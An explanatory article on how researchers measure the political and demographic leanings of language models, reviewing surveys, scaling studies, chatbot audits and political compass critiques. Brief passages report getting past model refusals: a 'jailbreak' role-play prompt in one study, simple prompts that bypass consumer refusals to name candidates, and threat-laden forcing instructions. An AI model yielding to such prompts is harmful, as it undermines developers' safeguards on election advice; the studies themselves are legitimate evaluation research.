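# Political and demographic leanings of language models within countries

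## What does it mean to say that a language model leans?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chat assistants run on these models, and people ask them political questions, such as whether the state should tax the rich more heavily, whether abortion should be legal, or how many immigrants a country should admit. The answers resemble the views of some citizens more than those of others. Researchers in computer science and political science have measured this resemblance since about 2023, and most of their studies place models left of centre on economic questions and liberal on social ones. Some also find the answers closest to those of educated, well-off and less religious people.

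*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from its contractors in July 2025, and that developers have since tuned their models against a variety of neutrality tests. The designers of these tests disagree about what counts as neutral, so a verdict on a model means little unless the reader knows what the tester compared the model with.

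### How a model comes to answer political questions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages in making a language model. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict text using billions or trillions of examples, much of the material from the internet. Whenever the model predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers, then reward outputs that people or other models rate highly and penalise those they rate badly.

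A language model can produce political opinions that nobody wrote into the program. Its training text includes manifestos, newspaper columns and many online quarrels, and to predict such text well, the model has to learn which arguments go with which positions. Post-training then narrows this range to one manner of answering. Either stage can make the model lean. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point to slanted training text and to the people whose feedback shapes the model, and add that the slant is often unintentional.

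### The two axes

Political scientists usually describe positions on two axes, because one does not capture enough. The *Chapel Hill Expert Survey 2017 Codebook* (Bakker, Hooghe and colleagues, 2018) defines both for a survey in which 228 experts placed 132 European parties on scales from 0 to 10, with 5 as the centre. On the economic axis, parties on the left want government to play an active role in the economy, while parties on the right want privatisation, lower taxes, less regulation and a leaner welfare state. The social axis runs from parties that favour wider personal freedoms, such as access to abortion and same-sex marriage, to parties that value order and tradition and want government to be a firm moral authority. *Measuring values in the British electorate* summarises the economic axis as a concern with equality and the social axis as a concern with personal freedom.

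Voters' attitudes are the reason for keeping the axes separate. *The Measurement of Core Beliefs and Values* (Cambridge University Press, online 2009) reports that analyses of British election surveys have consistently found that views on nationalisation, redistribution and government intervention go together and are largely unrelated to views on moral issues. Someone who wants higher taxes may therefore hold any opinion on censorship, and a study that reports only that a model is "on the left" does not show where the model stands on moral issues.

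British surveys place people on these axes by asking how far they agree with short statements. One economic item, in the appendix to *Agree to Agree*, is that government should redistribute income to the less well off. What Scotland Thinks, a site that collects Scottish polling, reproduces a six-item social scale, which includes the statements that schools should teach children to obey authority and that the death penalty is appropriate for some crimes. Agreeing with any of the six counts as authoritarian. Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence. A person or model with this tendency would look authoritarian on the scale even without a view on authority.

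In the United States, "liberal" means left of centre, usually on both the economic and social axes. In much of Europe it more often suggests free markets and limited government, and many liberal parties there are in the centre or on the centre-right. "Libertarian" in American usage normally implies support for both laissez-faire economics and civil liberties, but in the British scales it refers only to the permissive end of the social axis, regardless of economic views. Studies of language models often describe the models as "left-libertarian", meaning economically left and socially liberal. The term here does not refer to the school of political philosophy called left-libertarianism, which concerns the ownership of natural resources.

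### A lean is a pattern in answers

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's lean by its behaviour, which is the most workable approach available. A model leans if the positions it expresses when repeatedly asked political questions form a relatively stable pattern that fits on the scales used for human political actors. This definition makes no claim about beliefs. Political scientists already study legislators and judges this way, inferring their ideology from recorded votes without access to their convictions.

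Aldahoul and colleagues concede that the parallel with people has limits. Party loyalty, reputation and the discomfort of self-contradiction push people towards some coherence, but a model is under no such pressure. Its answers also depend much more on the questioner's phrasing. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe a model as having a family of response patterns, one for each role and set of instructions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also treats measured positions as products of the interaction rather than fixed inner properties. When researchers speak of *the* lean of a model, they generally mean its default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt contains no information about the user and assigns no role.

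A model's default leaning may depend on whether it is tested with its system prompt, the standing instructions that many assistants receive before every conversation. The developer Anthropic has found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six models and the issues of the 2026 Swedish election, counts a model as having a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its responses fall into one category. By that rule, GPT had a clear tendency on 84 of 107 issues and DeepSeek on 49. A clear tendency is not necessarily partisan, since on 77 of GPT's 84 issues the tendency was to give a neutral or ambivalent response. A tendency to give "pro" responses does not by itself show a left or right lean either, because "pro" means only that a response supports the proposition as worded, and the propositions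 point in different political directions.

An average score can also make a model with strong opinions on both sides look centrist. Suppose two models each answer four questions, scored from 0 (left) to 10 (right). One scores 5 every time and the other scores 0, 10, 0 and 10. Both average 5, but only the first takes centrist positions. Aldahoul and colleagues point out the same ambiguity among voters. By the classic estimates, fewer than a fifth of voters hold ideologically consistent views, and political scientists still dispute whether most apparent moderates are centrists on each issue or hold strong opinions that cancel out.

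### The trouble with "bias"

Most papers on the subject use the term "political bias", which Aldahoul and colleagues say political scientists avoid. In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. A thermometer that reads two degrees high is biased because there is a true temperature to compare it with. Political bias would have to be a departure from neutrality, which nobody can measure without knowing what counts as neutral.

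Fisher and colleagues argue that the middle of the political spectrum is not neutral, because moderate views are themselves a political position. They add that declining to take a side is not neutral either, since it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and recommend that developers approximate it, for example by presenting all reasonable views or labelling a slanted answer as slanted.

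Developers still use the word "bias" and have tried to give it a working definition. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side of a question that has several, and refusing to engage without good reason. Only the third concerns the opinions a model states. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Saying that a model leans is a weaker claim than saying it is biased, because it requires only a stated point of comparison, and researchers have used four such points.

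### Four yardsticks

Comparing a model with **the midpoint of a scale** is easiest, but where that midpoint falls depends on who wrote the questions. A questionnaire full of popular left-wing proposals will put most of the population left of its centre. Navigator Research's *2024 Post-Election Survey* found a majority of American voters closer to the progressive position than to the conservative one on economic issues, in a year when the Republican candidate won. Navigator is a progressive-aligned pollster and its wording may have contributed to the result, which would be another reason not to treat a scale's midpoint as the middle of a country.

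One way to measure a model's lean is to compare its answers with those of a representative sample of the national public. This baseline changes with the country and the year, which is appropriate if the question is whom a model resembles. But matching the public does not establish that a model is impartial. Stray and colleagues observe that nobody has argued that either the zero point of a test or the distribution of public opinion is "neutral".

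Researchers can take parties' positions from the parties' own statements or from expert surveys. The Chapel Hill survey averages its experts' scores for each party. *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe* (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025) introduces the 2024 round, with which the series covers 1999 to 2024. Because parties change their positions, a model whose answers never changed could end up further from one party and closer to another.

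**Equal treatment of opposed requests.** This measure compares a model's responses to opposing requests, regardless of where the model itself stands. Anthropic's version uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair making a request on one topic from two opposing perspectives, and an automated grader checks whether both responses have similar depth, engagement and evidence. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach by arguing that a person who hates cats is not biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. The paper scores symmetry of rhetoric separately from helpfulness, because a model that hedges everything looks balanced but is of little use, and one that argues enthusiastically for any cause is helpful but manipulative in both directions.

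Strictness varies widely within this last approach. GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. Its successor GPT-5.5 scored 38% for symmetry of rhetoric on the test by Phan and colleagues, whose grader checks for 38 manipulative techniques. The models differ, but so does the amount of asymmetry each grader checks for. Stray and colleagues would let citizens judge instead. They first discard any response if an alternative would raise approval on one side without lowering it on the other. They then call a remaining response neutral if it has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. A refusal that 20% of each side approve of has no gap, but it is discarded if 70% of each side would approve of some other response.

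Whether a model seems to lean can depend on what its answers are compared with. In a hypothetical case, researchers ask a model 100 times whether taxes on the rich should rise, and it agrees every time. In the same country, 65% of adults and three of the four parties also agree, including one party on the centre-right. The model's answer is left-wing relative to the midpoint, but it is also the majority view. Even so, none of its 100 answers reflects the 35% of adults who do not agree. In a country where only 35% of adults wanted the increase, the same answer would be a minority view. In the first country, the answer matches three parties, so the question is nearly useless for finding out which party the model is closest to.

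To find out whether the model treats both sides equally, someone has to ask it for one essay in favour of the tax increase and another against it. If the two are equally thorough, the model passes, whatever opinion it stated. A second model might decline to give an opinion on the tax and so look neutral on a questionnaire, with a score at the midpoint. It would still fail the paired test if it wrote a forceful essay for the increase and a heavily qualified one against it.

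### Political lean and demographic skew

Separate research examines which people a model's answers resemble. A model has a demographic skew if its answers are closer to those of one age, education, income or religious group than to those of another. These groups vote differently, so demographic skew and political lean tend to occur together, but neither can be used to measure the other.

NatCen's *A new generational divide?* (2023), from Britain's long-running survey of social attitudes, calls age the biggest demographic divide in British politics, with young people more likely to vote Labour and older people mostly voting Conservative. Yet until recently, younger and older people hardly differed on left-right values. For most of that time, it would have been wrong to infer that a model was economically left-wing because it gave answers typical of young people.

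An example with invented figures shows how loosely a model's political and demographic leanings can be connected. Suppose 35% of a country's voters are graduates, and 60% of graduates and 45% of everyone else vote for the left. The left then wins about 50% of the vote. A model that reproduced only the opinions of graduates, the most extreme educational skew possible, would favour the left by 60 to 40, putting the left's share only ten points higher than in the country. If a model instead reproduced only the opinions of left-wing voters, about 42% of whom are graduates, even this total political lean would produce an educational skew of just seven points. Religion and age also predict votes imperfectly. Surveys also cover matters such as family life or trust in other people, on which a model can resemble one generation or faith without its answers being left-wing or right-wing.

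### Three instruments

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of questionnaire. The political compass test places respondents on an economic and a social axis according to how strongly they agree or disagree with 62 statements. A voting-advice test, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, compares a user's answers on policy with those of the parties. *Studying party-voter congruence in the European elections 2024* (2025) uses data from another such test, Europartycheck, in which parties and voters answered on the same issues and scales. An opinion survey samples a population, so researchers can compare a model's answers with the distribution of human answers. Aldahoul and colleagues use 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed 60,000 Americans around each of the 2022 and 2024 elections.

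All three were designed for people and usually offer a fixed list of options. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of what users do with a model, because most users want an explanation or a draft and never ask it to choose from a list.

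## Which way do models lean on American political questions?

### What readers of the answers see

One way to meet OpenAI's objection is to let models write full answers and have members of the public judge them. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford did this in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and birthright citizenship (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Respondents then compared the answers in pairs, without seeing which model had written them. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, or about 18 per person, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

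On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. The Democrats' judgment carries more weight because people may well judge slant relative to their own views. A Republican who did so could call a centrist answer left-wing, while a Democrat would be slow to call an answer left-leaning.

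Respondents perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's, with OpenAI's about four times as strong. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok and advertises its commitment to unbiased output, came second among both Democrats and Republicans. Harrison reports that Google's and DeepSeek's models were on average statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This seems inconsistent with the counts of eight companies and seven, unless the two results use different averages. The study is therefore better evidence about the general direction of slant than about any one company.

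For example, respondents judged one model's answer about the death penalty to be left-leaning. The model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered that the United States should abolish the penalty because it allows no second chance and human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility of deterrence.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall then told the models to take a neutral stance. When asked about the death penalty, a Google model gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that Americans have no consensus. The neutral answers used words like "complex" and "balance" more often, and readers found them less slanted and of higher quality. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the instruction reduced perceived slant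 most among Republicans. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better coverage of both sides and how much from a more cautious tone.

Hall accepts that an accurate answer may not look neutral and that an inaccurate one may look neutral. He suspects that even a just-the-facts tone may strike some readers as biased. But most of the 30 topics center on conflicts between values, which makes it less likely that respondents were simply calling inconvenient facts left-wing. Hall also says that companies cannot yet use AI to predict how people will perceive an answer, a warning that applies to several later studies that use models as judges.

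### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to the models behind six chatbots, including Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles. The questions came from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that the models had to answer in 30 words with personalisation switched off, and that a reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite also gives the share of answers in each category, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

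| Model | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Every percentage in the table corresponds to a whole number out of 30, which suggests one scored answer per question. If so, GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, a gap far too wide to be due to chance. Grok's left lean is much less certain because it gave 12 left-only and 10 right-only answers, and scoring two answers differently would have made the counts equal.

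Mediaite calls Grok and Gemini by far the most balanced models. For both, left-only answers exceeded right-only answers by about seven percentage points. Gemini nearly always offered both sides, while Grok took one side in almost three-quarters of its answers, split roughly evenly between left and right. A user asking a single question would be more than twice as likely to get a two-sided answer from Claude as from Grok, even though Claude never gave a right-only answer.

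A model that would present both sides in a longer answer may drop one to stay within 30 words. But Gemini included both in 93% of its answers, so the limit cannot fully explain why GPT-5.5 did so in only 17%. The scoring is a greater worry, because only one reporter marked the answers and it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed. The *Post* did publish its code and check that the models answered consistently. Digital Trends adds that a test of short answers provides no evidence about how chatbots affect votes.

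The Decoder objects to the categories. On some of the topics, the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a one-sided answer might be better. Only Gemini offered an argument for using the American military to conquer territory, saying that it could help the economy, and a reader may reasonably doubt that including this argument improved the answer. The death penalty is a fairer example for critics of the models, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against it, while Gallup has found majority support among Americans for decades.

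### Models beside politicians and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues used political records, whereas the users and the reporter had relied on their own sense of left and right. They collected 1,221 floor votes by 1,327 members of Congress since 2007, 1,749 Supreme Court cases decided between 2006 and 2026, and survey answers from the Cooperative Election Study. They then told 43 models to act as a member of the House, a justice or a voter, and gave them the same bills, cases and survey questions.

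The method, known as scaling, infers political positions from patterns of agreement. Researchers make a table with a row for each person and a column for each vote, and add a language model's answers as another row. A computer then looks for the positions that best reproduce who sided with whom. The more often two people vote together, the closer their positions tend to be. Researchers don't have to decide beforehand which bills are conservative.

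For the Supreme Court, the standard version of this method gives each justice a position θ and each case two numbers, *a* and *b*. A justice's probability of voting for a particular side is F(*b*θ − *a*), where F converts any number into a probability. *a* sets how hard it is for that side to win votes, and *b* sets how sharply the case divides left from right. In a unanimous case, *b* can be close to zero, so the votes provide almost no information about a justice's position. Aldahoul and colleagues fixed the direction of the scale by putting Antonin Scalia at the conservative end and Ruth Bader Ginsburg at the liberal end.

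They scaled the survey differently, with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 46 answers that best spreads respondents out. That sum separates the parties well but captured only 32% of the variation in the answers.

The outcome is three scales, and models occupy different places on them:

- **Congress.** On the main partisan axis, models spread over nearly the whole gap between Democrats and Republicans. On a second axis, usually read as civil rights and social justice, Aldahoul and colleagues find them more liberal than most Democratic members. Their description of this axis is muddled, however, since it puts conservative attitudes at the top and most models above the Republicans.
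- **The Supreme Court.** Every model falls to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, the moderate conservatives. Most agree with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, partly because so many cases are unanimous or nearly so.
- **Voters.** Every model falls on the Democratic side. Strong Republicans average about +4.2 and strong Democrats about −3, and GPT-4o is among several models well to the left of the strong Democrats. Even the most conservative, which include two Claude models, are only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

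The models' ranking from liberal to conservative also changes between tasks. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is among the most conservative on the Congress and Court tasks and among the most liberal on the survey. Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE is among the most liberal on the Congress task and the most conservative on the survey. This should not happen if each model had one underlying position that affected its answers in every task.

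A likely reason is that the political choice is often plainer in survey questions than in descriptions of bills and cases. Members of Congress know which party is behind a bill and vote accordingly. A model given only a short description may not be able to tell, so its votes don't consistently follow either party. A model that voted at random would also fall between the parties, so that position is weak evidence of moderation. The survey is the better guide to how models respond when they can recognise the issue.

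Role-play does not seem to account for the survey result. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the questions without telling the models to pretend to be anyone, and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the two sets of answers agreed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It averaged about 0.7, as it did when they only reworded the instruction. Several models refused to take positions when told to answer "as an LLM", but kappa stayed above 0.6 for those that still answered most of the questions. A fair number of answers may have changed, but the overall lean is unlikely to have reversed.

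### Moderate averages and partisan answers

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that models appear moderate because their strongly partisan positions offset each other. For example, Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, is liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Among the eight models they compared issue by issue, Claude gave the most conservative answers on abortion and Gemini gave the most conservative answers on climate. GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan, with positions close to those of strong Democrats or to their left on almost every issue.

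The survey data support only part of this argument. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% are more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The liberal tilt is strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most models fall between the average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican.

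Their measure of inconsistency gives a similar result. They score each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and take the variance. If a share *p* of the answers is liberal, the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when all the answers are on one side and 1 when they split evenly. The median voter has a variance of 0.79 (a split of about 73 to 27). Models average 0.60 (about 82 to 18), and strong partisans 0.61. On survey questions, models are therefore more one-sided than the median voter and about as one-sided as strong partisans.

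Offsetting is clearer in Supreme Court cases. The median model's variance in how often it sides with each party's appointees is 0.99, which is close to an even split. For bills in Congress the variance is 0.66, which the paper also describes as essentially fifty-fifty, but by the same formula the split is nearer 79 to 21. An even split does not by itself show strong opinions on both sides, because a model that cannot identify the conservative side would also produce one.

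In *Beyond partisan leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East on nine American topics, taking most of their questions from the American National Election Studies. For the four topics they classed as highly polarised (the presidential election, immigration, abortion, and which party handles which problems better), they computed a partisan score that reflects both the direction and the consistency of a model's answers. For the other five (foreign policy, discrimination, climate change, misinformation and the country's most important problem), they measured how much concern or engagement a model expressed.

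Most models leaned centre-left or left on the polarised topics. On the other topics, they differed in how much they engaged and fell into four groups. Neither a model's size nor whether its developer had released it openly predicted its behaviour well. Peng and colleagues infer that developers' training choices and institutional setting matter more, but finding that size and open release matter little does not establish this.

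Two design choices affect how widely the result applies. When models might refuse a question, Peng and colleagues also used a "jailbreak" prompt, which told the model to play a character free of its usual rules. This produces more answers, but a user who asks the question directly may never see them. They also classed climate change as less polarised and so left it out of the partisan score, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues found climate to be one of the issues on which models lean furthest left. The models date from April 2023 to September 2024, so the results are best read as describing models from that period.

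Models show a smaller lean in ordinary conversation than on survey questions. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 real users' political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three AI judges then labeled each response, including the original GPT answers, as liberal, conservative or neutral. On the 883 questions that all three judges labeled, most responses from every model were neutral, from 64% for Mistral Large 3 to 81% for the original GPT answers. Liberal responses outnumbered conservative ones for every model, by 6 percentage points for the original answers and by nearly 24 for Mistral Large 3.

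The judges agreed with one another only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.38. The paper also wrongly states that they came from laboratories with no model in the comparison. Anthropic and Mistral each supplied both a judge and a model being compared, and OpenAI supplied the third judge and the original answers. The models' common direction is probably right, but small differences between them are not very reliable. In a separate experiment with 1,523 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues found that models told to argue one side shifted opinions by over ten percentage points more than models left to talk naturally, which had no detectable effect.

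### Which candidate should I vote for?

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked models to choose between actual candidates in that year's midterm elections. The study covered nearly 500 congressional and gubernatorial races, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The researchers queried the models through their developer interfaces and told them to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, while Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

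These percentages show the direction of a model's lean much better than its strength, because the prompt required the model to name a candidate. A model that favored the Democrat very slightly in every race would name the Democrat every time, just as a fervent supporter would. Most of the other tests allowed models to present both sides instead.

Local opinion had some effect on the choices. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, states that GPT still picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts (85%), while Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones (65%). Both models picked the locally dominant party more often in these districts than they did overall, and the difference was considerably larger for Grok. Grok was also more willing to recommend a Democrat when the Republican faced a serious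 scandal, such as accusations of sexual harassment.

The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer the same direct question. OpenAI argued that the consumer version's behaviour is what matters, since most people use the app and few use the developer interface. Parikh replied that simple prompts get round the refusal and produce much the same recommendations. He also worried about less direct questions, such as which issues matter most, where a model can favour a side without naming anyone.

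For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and sent questions through their accounts in the last days before the vote. One example was whom to support if the user cared most about the cost of living. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to questions of this kind, which supports OpenAI's description of its product.

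The restraint weakened after election day. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a second round about a week later, in which 167 users asked whom they *should have* voted for. This time ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Half of these answers came with its memory of the user switched off, so it was not just repeating users' known preferences. The researchers could not tell whether the change came from the election being over or from the question being in the past tense. ChatGPT had also stopped citing Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that had appeared in 78% of its voting-advice answers before the election.

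A chatbot can decline to name a candidate and still favour one side in the rest of what it writes. On a set of news questions repeated in both rounds, two AI judges rated ChatGPT's answers almost one point towards the Democratic side, on a scale of three points in each direction. Some of that lean may reflect accurate reporting of unfavourable news about the Republican administration then in office. The figure also depends on AI judges, and Hall had doubted the year before that they could stand in for human readers.

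### Is Grok an exception?

Grok 4.7's choices in the midterm races contradict the claim that every model favours the left in every task. Earlier evidence had mostly suggested that Grok leaned left. In May 2025, respondents ranked xAI's models second for left-leaning slant. On election day that November, PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) collected screenshots in which Grok recommended straight Democratic tickets. PJ Media is a conservative outlet, and the screenshots are anecdotal. When its own writer asked, Grok recommended no candidate for Virginia or New York, only a "yes" vote on a Democratic-backed redistricting measure in California.

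xAI may have moved Grok to the right in the following year, but Convovo's results suggest a more complicated explanation. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with internet search switched off. GPT still chose 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. Grok no longer preferred Republicans. It declined to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three.

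Parikh concluded that GPT's preference comes from its training, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds. Grok searched more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more often for their positions on healthcare and abortion. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press and Reddit. GPT searched more often for the Democrat alone, and Grok was more likely to search for both candidates.

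Parikh may overstate the contrast. Grok has to choose its search terms, and training could have produced a habit of searching for crime before healthcare. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* also reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens, or short pieces of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If these contained instructions about politics or sources, the 92% would reflect xAI's product settings at least as much as the trained model. Thirty races are also a small sample, and a model without search may refuse because it knows too little about the candidates.

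Studies that do not involve choosing a candidate disagree about Grok. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, a July 2026 audit of two online encyclopedias, calls the evidence mixed, citing some evaluations that put Grok with the left-leaning majority and another in which it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were on average the most conservative but still fell on the Democratic side of the survey scale.

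The replayed conversations suggest how such different verdicts can arise. Judges labelled 13% of Grok 4.1 Fast's responses conservative, the highest share of any model, and 20% liberal. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance, but was as liberal as any model on criminal justice and economic systems. A test heavy in national security questions would make it look right-wing, unlike one about prisons and inequality. By a rough calculation, though, about a third of the conservative share comes from prompts for alternate histories about Nazi Germany, which have little to do with American conservatism.

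In the *Post*'s test, Grok 4.3 gave an exclusively right-leaning answer on transgender rights. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's publicly stated view and suspects that someone adjusted the model on that subject. The suspicion is reasonable, but one answer out of 30 isn't enough to confirm it.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, shows a similar pattern. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's version reads as the work of a more conservative author for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats. The politician's own ideology explains the difference, because Grokipedia moves the biographies of the most conservative politicians further right and those of the most liberal further left. Koch and Posztos looked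 for favouritism towards Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money, and found none. Because Wikipedia is the baseline, the study shows how the two encyclopedias differ but not which is closer to neutral.

Grok also differed from the other five models in the Swedish study of writing assistance. Only its responses were as close to the right-wing Moderates as to the Social Democrats. But every model leaned towards the Democrats in a similar test on American issues, published in 2026 by Röttger and colleagues and cited in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*.

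## What does a political compass test measure when a language model takes it?

Researchers were giving ChatGPT the political compass test by January 2023, and the test is a major reason models are commonly described as left-libertarian. It is free and quick, and it places any model at a point on a chart. Bernardelle and colleagues defend it as a consistent basis for comparing many models, but limit their own claims to positions on the test. How much a reader can learn from a position depends on how the website calculates it and how researchers get the model to answer.

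### From 62 answers to two coordinates

The 62 statements are single sentences, such as "all authority should be questioned" and "the rich are too highly taxed". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) counts 14 about the economy, 18 about personal values, 12 about wider society, and the rest about religion, sex and the respondent's view of their country and the world. For each statement the respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then combines the answers into two weighted sums, an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

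The website does not publish the weights, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recovered them in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 complete sets of random answers and recorded the resulting coordinates. Because each coordinate is a weighted sum, they could estimate the weights by linear regression. They used 322 sets to estimate the weights, then predicted the coordinates of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points.

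In this reconstruction, 18 statements count toward the economic axis and 43 toward the social axis, and none counts toward both. These include "astrology accurately explains many things". The remaining statement, that a free market requires restrictions on monopolies, has no effect. Debevc and colleagues confirmed on the website that the coordinates stay the same whichever option a respondent picks for it.

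Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average and the social score by 0.47. Multiplying these figures by 18 and 43 respectively gives about 20 in each case, the full length of each axis. The economic score therefore depends on a small number of heavily weighted answers, and reversing two of them can move a model's score by more than two points.

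### Why a score near the centre may not be moderate

Each scored statement has two answer options on each side of its axis, so a respondent who picks at random will score (0, 0) on average. A single attempt will typically land about two points away on the economic axis and a little over one on the social axis. A model whose answers don't depend on what the statements mean can therefore appear moderate.

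This seems to have happened with Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of the eight models that Debevc and colleagues tested. Its preferred answer was a "strongly" option on nearly 80% of the statements, yet it landed near the centre. Only half of its answers pointed in the left or libertarian direction, as would be expected from random answers. For Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model from the same Google family, the shares were 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones. The larger model's distance from the centre shows that it was responding to the content of the statements, but not that it was more ideological than the small one.

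A model can also answer more moderately and still lean to one side. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of economic statements on which it preferred a "strongly" option fell from 61% to 21%, but the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%. The instruction mostly changed how strongly the model answered, and a reader who saw only the coordinates could easily mistake this for a change of position.

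### Forced choice

Many models respond to a political statement by setting out both sides, which the test does not allow. Researchers have usually dealt with this by adding a forced-choice instruction, which tells the model to pick one of the listed options and write nothing else. Röttger and colleagues, who made the first systematic critique of this practice, found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies that had used the compass test on language models forced a choice.

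They then gave ten models the statements and the four options without the instruction. They ran this test in January 2024, and developers have since replaced the models. Five of the ten, including all four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave a valid answer to at most one of the 62 statements. A version of Mistral 7B had the highest rate of valid answers, at 76%. Of 100 invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues read, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion. Most of the 100 presented arguments for both sides, and six were refusals.

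Stronger pressure to answer affected the models differently. The mildest of the four instructions told the model to answer only with the label. The most extreme added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 81% of statements under all four instructions, while GPT-4 gave few or none. Meta's Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but largely stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned terrible consequences.

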